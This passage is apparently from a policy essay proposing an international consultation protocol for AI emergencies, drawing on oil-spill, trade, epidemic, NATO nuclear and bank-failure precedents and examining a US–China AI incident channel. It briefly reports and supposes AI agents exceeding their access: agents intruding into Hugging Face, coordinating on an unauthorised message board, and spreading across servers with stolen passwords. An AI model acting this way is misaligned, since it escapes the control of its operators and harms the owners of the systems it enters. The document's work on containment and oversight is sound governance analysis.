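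Countries had done the same during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when nearly a quarter of the WHO's members introduced travel bans or other measures that it hadn't called for, according to the independent panel that assessed its response.

The travel bans that followed the discovery of the Omicron variant exposed a different problem. Whatever their effect on public health, they showed other governments that a country can lose tourists by giving an honest early warning. South African scientists announced the variant on November 25, 2021, and the WHO named it the next day. *Revisiting the legality of travel restrictions under international law during COVID-19* reports that governments began banning travel within hours, and that over 30 countries had restricted travel to and from southern Africa within days. South Africa complained that it was being punished.

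A developer that reports a dangerous ability in its own model faces the same risk. If the first response is an order to shut the model down worldwide, rival developers will notice and may report less. The coordinating group would do better to contact the developer first after a voluntary report, unless the danger is already spreading.

Public health also has advantages that AI lacks. Most countries accept the WHO as the place to report an outbreak, and laboratories can confirm within days that a virus is present. A virus also can't learn that officials are discussing it and change its behaviour in response.

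### Nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, European members of NATO depended on American nuclear weapons but had no say in their use. Ministers addressed this at a meeting in Athens, which produced procedures that NATO (1962) called the "Athens guidelines". According to NATO's history of its Nuclear Planning Group, the guidelines were the alliance's first attempt to build a consensus on nuclear policy.

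The United States and Britain said that they would consult their allies before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, if time and circumstances permitted. The allies expected no discussion if the Soviet Union launched an unmistakable nuclear attack on Western Europe, but they expected some chance to talk after a conventional attack or a smaller nuclear strike. Agreeing in advance which scenarios were likely to leave time was a sensible way to write an urgency exception, but the country with the weapons still decided whether the exception applied.

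No NATO member has used a nuclear weapon since, so the promise is untested. The closest it came to a test was in October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On the night of October 24, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned President Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. The message reached Secretary of State Henry Kissinger at about 9:35pm. Before midnight, a small group of senior officials raised the alert level of American forces around the world, including nuclear forces and troops based in allied countries.

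Kissinger told the British ambassador soon after the order, and the NATO Council heard hours later. Several European governments were angry that they had been exposed to the risk of a Soviet response without being consulted.

The alert didn't break the Athens guidelines, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But the episode shows how Washington understood "if time permits". Its officials had about two hours, which was enough for a few phone calls though probably not for a meeting of the whole alliance. Secrecy wasn't much of an obstacle either, since the alert was meant to impress the Soviets, who had to notice it. Kissinger more likely didn't consult the allies because he expected them to object. Most European allies had already refused to let American planes supplying Israel use their bases or airspace, and he didn't need their permission for the alert.

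The alert may have worked, because the next day the Soviet Union dropped the idea of sending troops. Historians disagree about whether it would have done so without the alert. If the allies had talked Washington out of the alert, that could have been a mistake.

The allies responded by seeking a stronger commitment to consult. In a declaration of June 1974, they resolved to keep each other fully informed and to strengthen the practice of "frank and timely" consultation. Kissinger denied that this created a legal duty. NATO already had permanent consultative bodies. Its own study of the years 1949 to 1962 describes them as one of its main achievements, but also notes that NATO documents repeatedly refer to imperfections. A standing forum makes quick consultation possible, but it did not ensure that the United States, NATO's most powerful member, used it in 1973.

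That is a bad sign for any group in which the United States or China would be most likely to act. However, an AI emergency will often leave more time for consultation than a nuclear one. Officials in 1973 were planning for missiles that could arrive in half an hour, whereas a training run may have weeks left.

### Failing banks

Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have prepared together for the failure of very large banks. Each bank has a crisis management group, in which its home regulators meet the main regulators from other countries where it does a lot of business. The standards come from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, and they aren't legally binding.

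The standards have something like an urgency exception. A host regulator should normally support the home country's plan, but in exceptional cases it may act on its own, for instance if the home regulator is doing nothing. Before acting, it should notify and consult the home regulator. The home regulator's duties are mostly to plan, share information and cooperate, and the standards don't set a fixed number of hours for doing so.

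The most important test came in March 2023, when customers were rapidly pulling money out of Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank with large operations in London and New York. Its shares collapsed on Wednesday, March 15. By Sunday evening, the Swiss authorities had arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. British and American officials welcomed the deal that evening and said they had been in close contact with the Swiss.

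In its review that October, the Financial Stability Board found that the earlier planning had been worthwhile. The Swiss chose a takeover, but the planning had given them a workable alternative, in which the bank's creditors would have absorbed its losses. The board also found that American securities law could have complicated that alternative and that banks needed better access to emergency funding. It wanted home regulators to communicate better with countries outside the core of the group.

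This last weakness was visible within hours. The Swiss deal wiped out bonds worth about 16 billion Swiss francs while shareholders still received something, the reverse of the usual order. On Monday, European Union and British regulators publicly promised investors that, under their own rules, shareholders would take losses first. They might have had to say this anyway. But the Swiss decision affected bond markets in countries that had little part in it, and regulators there had to contain the damage in public.

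Review took much longer than the rescue, and nobody could have undone the takeover in the meantime. The bondholders waited two and a half years for a first ruling. In October 2025, a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked a sufficient legal basis for cancelling the bonds, and the regulator said it would appeal.

This precedent is the most encouraging of the five for AI. The regulators knew each other, had the bank's documents and had discussed what they would do if it failed. They also depended on each other, because one regulator alone can't properly rescue or wind down a bank with offices in three countries. If an AI agent ran on several companies' machines, those companies would depend on each other in a similar way to stop it.

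But bank regulators have a right to inspect a bank's books in normal times, and no comparable group has that access to frontier AI developers. The regulators also had a natural deadline, since they wanted a solution before Asian markets opened on Monday morning. Switzerland, Britain and the United States all wanted to avoid a panic. In an emergency where a Chinese model alarmed Washington, the US and Chinese governments might not even agree on what a good outcome was.

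### What went with compliance

The table sets out the five precedents together. Under "record" it gives the best evidence available, which is thin in most rows.

| Case | Trigger | Duty before | Duty after | Time limit | Review | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spills | Grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after a shipping accident | Consult affected states and notify owners, except in extreme urgency | Notify everyone concerned | None fixed, but measures must stop once the danger is dealt with | Conciliation, then arbitration, with compensation for excessive measures | No systematic count of consultations |
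| Imports | Serious injury from imports, in critical circumstances | Notify WTO members | Consult immediately | 200 days | A full investigation, WTO disputes and possible retaliation | The EU confirmed 7 of 15 steel measures in 2002, but there is no overall rate |
| Epidemics | An extra health measure that significantly disrupts traffic | None | Give the WHO reasons within 48 hours | No expiry, but a review within three months | The WHO may ask for reconsideration | 23 of 72 countries had reported by February 7, 2020 |
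| Nuclear weapons | Possible use of nuclear weapons | Consult allies, if time and circumstances permit | None specified | None | None | No use since 1962, and most allies heard late about the 1973 alert |
| Banks | The failure of a large international bank | Plan and share information, and consult the home regulator before a host acts alone | No general rule | None | National courts and a review by the Financial Stability Board | The core group was in close contact in 2023, but others needed better communication |

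Whether governments consult seems to depend more on whether they need others' help than on how the duty is worded. Swiss regulators needed cooperation from London and New York, and kept in touch with them. The United States could raise its alert level in 1973 without its allies, and did not consult most of them. If seriousness were what made governments consult, the United States should have consulted more than the Swiss regulators did, because the Athens guidelines covered a graver decision than anything in the banking standards.

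The consequences of not complying probably also explain some of the difference between trade and health. A government that imposes a safeguard expects retaliation if it mishandles the process, and a provisional measure ends unless the government does the work to replace it. A country that ignored the 48-hour rule in 2020 lost nothing. But trade officials also had much more time, and they were dealing with steel rather than a new virus.

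Preparation helped when it was specific. The bank regulators had planned for the failure of that particular bank, while NATO had a permanent council and general guidelines that didn't mention alerts. The effect of preparation is hard to separate from the other explanations, because countries tend to prepare together when they already expect to need each other.

None of these patterns is well supported, because there are only five precedents, most of the evidence about each comes from one or two episodes, and people usually study the episodes that went wrong. For example, the oil spill rules may have led to dozens of quiet, useful conversations between coastal states and flag states that barely appear in the published record.

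If the pattern holds for AI, how far governments obey a duty to consult will depend partly on the type of intervention. A government that wants to cut off another country's supply of chips needs help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, so it will probably consult them even without a rule. A government with power over the company that runs a model can act without other countries' help. The United States could switch off Fable 5 with a single letter in June, so a promise to consult Britain or Japan first would have needed some consequence for breaking it.

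## What would a consultation protocol for AI emergencies need to contain?

A good protocol would let a member take reversible steps immediately but require it to call the other members right away. Each step would end within days unless someone else who has checked the evidence wants it to continue. The members need to agree on the details beforehand, because officials with a few hours to stop a system won't have time to negotiate who gets a vote.

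Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree on much until a crisis forces them to. Their paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, therefore recommends drafting agreements now and keeping them ready. The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in cooling. Officials had a full draft years before enough governments wanted it.

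A protocol can help in the first crisis only if governments adopt it beforehand. Much of it needs no treaty, as Wilkinson and colleagues also point out. This month, national AI safety institutes could exchange duty officers' phone numbers and agree on a form for sharing evidence.

### What starts it, and who gets the call

A protocol could start when a model crosses a measured threshold, when a certain kind of event happens, or whenever a member is worried enough to call.

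The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, published a framework in July 2025 that uses thresholds. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that approaches a "yellow line" gets extra safeguards and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can have its development or release limited. A September 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, similarly called for institutions for emergency preparedness and an international body that would get countries to register models, disclose information about them and set "tripwires". Wilkinson and colleagues want governments' emergency powers to take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance.

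Thresholds are hard to dispute during an emergency, and nervous officials can treat them as permission to act. But tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable, and any list of thresholds will miss some dangers. Few people writing one in 2025 would have included agents that coordinate on an unauthorised message board. So any member should also be able to start the protocol on its own judgement. Crossing a yellow line should start a call automatically, because a needless call does far less harm than a needless shutdown. A shutdown should start automatically only if the danger is moving too fast for people to respond.

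The trigger can also be too sensitive. If each of OpenAI's more than 100 notices about its agents had triggered a call to every government, duty officers would soon have stopped answering.

The person who gets the call could be a political leader, a diplomat or a technical expert. Britain's experience with WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in May 2017, supports choosing the expert. Wilkinson and colleagues write that specialists shared information informally but quickly and effectively. By the evening of the attack, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a web domain, a technical fix that a call between two prime ministers would not have produced.

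An expert usually can't order a shutdown, so each member should list one technical contact and one official with the power to act, with a deputy for each. Developers need to do the same, since they have most of the evidence and are often the only ones who can shut the system down.

Wilkinson and colleagues also propose cross-border rapid-response teams, like those the World Health Organization sends to outbreaks. They would base the teams in the network of AI safety institutes and start with countries that already share intelligence, such as the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). Starting with these countries is realistic, but it leaves out China, the country whose actions Washington is most likely to misread.

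### What to share, and how long to wait

The caller could share all its evidence, a summary, or only a warning. A full file is slow to prepare and dangerous to leak, and a bare warning gives the others nothing to check. A one-page form would do for the first call. It should give:

- the system and version, and who runs it,
- what someone has observed, and who else has confirmed it,
- the step the caller plans, and whom it will affect,
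- when the caller will decide, and why it can't wait longer,
- what evidence would change the caller's mind.

The last item gives the others something specific to look for. Members who need to repeat a test can then receive the method separately. The form should also say that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, a principle from the EU's code of practice that Zhang and colleagues mention. Otherwise developers' lawyers will remove anything useful.

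Since no single waiting period suits both fast and slow dangers, the caller should choose the deadline and defend the choice afterwards.

A fixed period can still work if someone is allowed to act before it starts. *Article III* of MIRI's draft treaty, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows this. When inaction would create a security risk, the director-general of the treaty's agency can immediately change the limits on computing power for training, the size of chip cluster the treaty covers, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs approval from the 15-member Executive Council. If the council hasn't reached consensus after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting.

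The director-general acts first, so the council can spend 24 hours discussing the change while the new limits already apply. The power only covers changes to the rules. The director-general can't order a particular data centre to switch off, although a lower limit could make a current training run illegal overnight. The article doesn't say whether the director-general can issue a slightly different change on day 31 and start another 30 days.

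The version MIRI published in November 2025 differs because its council has only two members, the United States and China, and decides unanimously. If they still disagreed after 24 hours, a majority vote could not settle the matter.

### Does silence count as agreement?

The protocol would need to say how to count silence, since some members may not reply in time because they are asleep, on a plane or waiting for a minister's approval. Counting silence as an objection would let a member block a step by not answering, while counting it as agreement would let the caller claim support from people who never saw the evidence.

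The earlier example of five parties, with a 10% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, shows how much this matters. Suppose one party has already stopped a system, and the stop can continue only if at least one of the other four agrees.

| How the other four respond | Chance that an unnecessary stop continues | Chance that a justified stop continues |
|---|---|---|
| All of them answer | 34% | 99.8% |
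| Each is silent half the time, and silence counts as agreement | 96% | 99.99% |
| Each is silent half the time, and silence counts for nothing | 19% | 87% |
| Each is silent a tenth of the time, and silence counts for nothing | 31% | 99.4% |

Counting unanswered calls as agreement makes the check almost useless, because nearly every unnecessary stop continues. Not counting them is better, but if half the calls go unanswered, 13% of justified stops end too early. Deputies and rehearsals can reduce that share to below 1%.

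The protocol needs different defaults for starting a step and extending it. If those consulted don't reply, a party should still be able to take a reversible step, but it shouldn't treat their silence as support for continuing it.

MIRI's draft handles absence less well. Two-thirds of the council must attend, so six of its 15 members can defeat an emergency change by staying away until the 30 days run out. If exactly ten attend and all vote, six votes can confirm the change.

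The parties consulted should be able to object to a reversible step but not block it. To make sure their objections are considered, the protocol can require the party planning to act to answer each one in writing before it acts, or within a day afterwards if the matter is urgent. The record on oil spills suggests that a party may avoid asking for advice that could later be used against it. People claiming compensation therefore shouldn't be able to rely on the objections, though reviewers should still see them. Physical attacks need a stricter rule, because a later vote can't undo them.

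### What a party may do before anyone answers

Members should list the steps that anyone in charge of a system can take without asking, from least to most disruptive. The list could start with cutting an agent's internet access and revoking its passwords, then move to blocking one kind of request and pausing a training run at a saved copy, and end with suspending a whole service. Whoever acts should use the mildest step likely to work. In June, blocking only requests about software vulnerabilities might have been enough, and everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

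Wilkinson and colleagues ask developers to build a circuit breaker and a kill switch into their systems. A circuit breaker interrupts a model when its output meets certain conditions, for example when it solves the main problem holding back someone planning a chemical attack. A kill switch shuts down or pauses the system. They also propose giving governments temporary powers to demand data and restrict operations, subject to court oversight and strict transparency.

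Some steps shouldn't be on the list. Deleting a model's weights is irreversible and destroys the evidence that reviewers need. Breaking into someone else's computers to remove an agent could look like an attack, especially if the computers are in another country.

How soon a measure should lapse depends on what it interrupts. Thirty days is reasonable for a limit on training, but long for a service that businesses use every day. A week gives members time to repeat a test. Each extension should also need more support than the last. The caller would decide alone on the first week, but would need the agreement of one other member for the second and two for the third. With the same error rates, and if all four other members answer, 34% of unnecessary stops would last into a second week and only 5% into a third, while 97% of justified stops would reach the third.

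Under that rule, the US government would have needed one ally's support on June 19 to keep Fable 5 suspended, and two allies' support on June 26. Anthropic finished restoring access on July 1, so the rule would have brought access back at most a couple of weeks sooner. The larger benefit is that officials would have had to show somebody their evidence. When a measure lapses, the developer may restart the system but doesn't have to.

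The decision to extend a measure needs a quick technical check. A fuller review can follow within, say, 90 days, and should ask whether the stop was necessary, whether a milder one would have worked and whether there was time to consult. The party that acted shouldn't review itself, and courts are usually too slow to help with the next emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the network of AI safety institutes or the UN's scientific panel on AI could audit efforts to prevent a crisis. The institutes probably know more about testing, but they belong to governments, so the reviewers should come from countries that neither ordered the stop nor host the developer.

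Members then have to practise. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend scenario exercises, and found support for them among the people they interviewed. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, created after the Cuban missile crisis, have traditionally tested it every hour. An AI protocol needs fewer tests, but some should be unannounced and held at weekends, when the July agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face. The exercises should measure how long it takes to stop a real system, so that members discover delays like the five and a half hours OpenAI needed on July 19 before an emergency.

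Half of the exercises should involve systems that turn out to be safe, because people who rehearse only disasters learn that they should always stop.

### Two emergencies under the same rules

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute tests it and finds it can take control of the software that runs power stations. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic, and the US government is considering blocking the release.

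| Day | Step | Before or after the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer cuts the model's internet access and limits its use inside the company, without asking anyone. | Before |
| 1 | The British institute sends the form to every member, and the test itself to two of them. The US government announces that it will decide on day 14. | Before |
| 2–9 | The two members repeat the test in different ways. They send in their results before seeing each other's. The developer submits its own evidence. | Before |
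| 10–13 | The members discuss the results, and the US government answers their objections in writing. | Before |
| 14 | The US government orders the developer not to release the model on day 21. | The block |
| 15 | The developer tells customers who were preparing to use it. | After |
| 28 | The order lapses unless at least one other member supports it. | After |
| 35 | The order lapses unless at least two other members support it. | After |
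| By 104 | Outside reviewers publish their findings. | After |

Almost all the consultation happens before the block, and waiting adds very little risk because the developer has already restricted the model. The main remaining risk is that someone steals the weights during those two weeks. If the developer finds an intruder on day 5, the US government should decide sooner.

Suppose instead that a Japanese hosting company finds unknown AI agents on its servers at 2am on a Saturday. The agents are using stolen passwords to move onto machines in Canada and the United States.

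| Time since discovery | Step | Before or after the first stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | The company disconnects the affected machines and cancels the passwords. | The first stop |
| 15 minutes | It phones the Japanese duty officer. | After |
| 30 minutes | The duty officer phones all the other members at once, on lines the agents can't reach. Each asks its hosting companies to disconnect affected machines, and its developers whether they recognise the agents. | After |
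| 90 minutes | An American developer recognises one of its own server names and cuts the agents off from its model. | After |
| 3 hours | Japan and the developer send every member the form. | After |
| 1 day | The members compare records to see whether any agents are still running. | After |
| 7 days | Any remaining restriction on the developer's service lapses unless another member supports it. | After |
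| By 90 days | Outside reviewers publish their findings. | After |

The first stop happens without consultation, as it should. The calls are still urgent because the Japanese company can protect only its own machines. Sending clues such as server names to every major developer in the first half hour could also identify the agents' owner much sooner than in July.

Even in this emergency, the developer has time for a short consultation on one decision, whether to suspend the whole model. It may have to do so if it can't separate the agents from its ordinary customers, and the suspension could affect hospitals. In a 20-minute call, the developer might learn that the other members have already contained the agents, or that it needs to act immediately. The protocol helps less if the agents have stolen the weights and run the model on other people's computers. The developer then has nothing to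 switch off, and stopping the agents depends on every hosting company that receives the call.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The closest thing to a consultation protocol between rival powers is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. It covers warnings, but nothing made public so far requires consultation.

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media's account of the same talks mentioned only "issues relating to AI" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). On September 25, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The United States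 calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". China's statement the next day called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (The Express Tribune).

AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and saying China agreed, whereas Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

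Bessent gave more detail on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the wider dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. He also expected them to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. But he gave no start date and didn't explain how either side would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

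The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19. Their main agreement on AI was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it, as Bessent said the next day (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had asked for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump told reporters that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026), but in Shenzhen he had also opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working or published rules for it.

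Washington and Beijing have publicly described an arrangement even narrower than notification in the sense used here. Each would tell the other about an incident, but not necessarily about a step it plans to take in response. If Washington decided to disable a Chinese model after a cyberattack, nothing announced so far would oblige it to tell Beijing first. The dialogue could become a place for consultation, but meetings every few months would be too infrequent for an emergency that lasts a weekend.

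Nobody has publicly defined a "serious incident" either, and experts who spoke to the US broadcaster VOA had different ideas. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the intrusion there would clearly have met Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's. Triolo's is the better trigger for a warning, because a warning sent after a hospital has shut down is late. But it should cover only intrusions above some minimum size, or the two governments will spend their time reporting trivial ones.

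It is also unclear who the contacts would be. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China, and he set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Both men mainly handle economic policy. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wanted incidents that affect nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly. A sensible arrangement would have experts answer the phone and give them a short list of incidents that they must report to the leaders immediately.

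A government can't warn anyone about an incident that a company hasn't reported to it. Triolo pointed out that the United States and China would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the reporting rules in California and New York mainly inform state authorities. China's guidelines divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, but they are only guidance, and the United States doesn't use the same scale. The EU's code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which would be far too slow a deadline for either government to copy.

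The channel would probably do nothing in the power-station example, because a worrying test result isn't yet an incident. It could help a great deal in the example of the spreading agents if some of them reached Chinese servers, but only after someone found out and told the right government.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. But two named contacts on each side, a shared form and a monthly test call would make the existing promise usable without reducing either country's lead.

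### How it could still go wrong

A member may claim that it has no time to consult when it does. The form makes this easier to catch because the member has to explain its deadline when it acts. Reviewers can then check when the decision-maker received the evidence. If the member spent two days preparing an order, it had time to consult the others. A member that invents urgency should lose the right to act first for a year, except against systems on its own territory. Reviewers should apply this penalty only to invented urgency, since members who fear punishment for an honest false alarm will hesitate when a danger is real.

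A developer gains little by stalling before a reversible step, but stalling becomes more tempting afterwards. If the developer wants its service back, it can withhold its records so that no other member can confirm the danger before the week ends. The seven-day period should therefore pause while the developer refuses to provide evidence that the protocol entitles members to see.

If a claim is difficult to check because the evidence is secret, a government could give the group a digital fingerprint of its file when it acts. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but it changes if anyone edits them. Reviewers with security clearances could later confirm that the government had the evidence at the time and hadn't changed it since. The fingerprint can't show that the evidence was true, so at least one outsider should also read the file before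 the members extend a measure.

Claims about who is responsible cause particular trouble. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how disputes over the origin of COVID-19 fed political division, and they recommend joint investigations so that several governments can endorse the same finding. A warning shouldn't have to wait for such an investigation. The first call can report that agents are spreading and list the affected machines, leaving the question of who launched them for later. This matters for calls between Washington and Beijing. Frudd reported that Bessent said on November 20 that any AI-based attack comes from predominantly Chinese foreign models, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. If American officials already blame Chinese models, they may not give a fair hearing to a Chinese warning about an American one.

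Finally, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined even though the equipment worked. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful when relations are tense, provided both sides protect the sensitive information they receive. It will have to work under such tension, because the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

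The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has proposals for both kinds of silence. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking. People who speak every month about small incidents are more likely to answer a call about a large one. For technical failures, the institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. An AI protocol would need something similar if the system causing the emergency could disrupt ordinary networks.

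The protocol should also state what the caller does if no one answers. The caller could try the deputy and then the embassy, send the form to both, record the attempts and go ahead with reversible steps. An unanswered call isn't evidence of hostile intent, and it shouldn't count as consultation if the caller is considering an attack.
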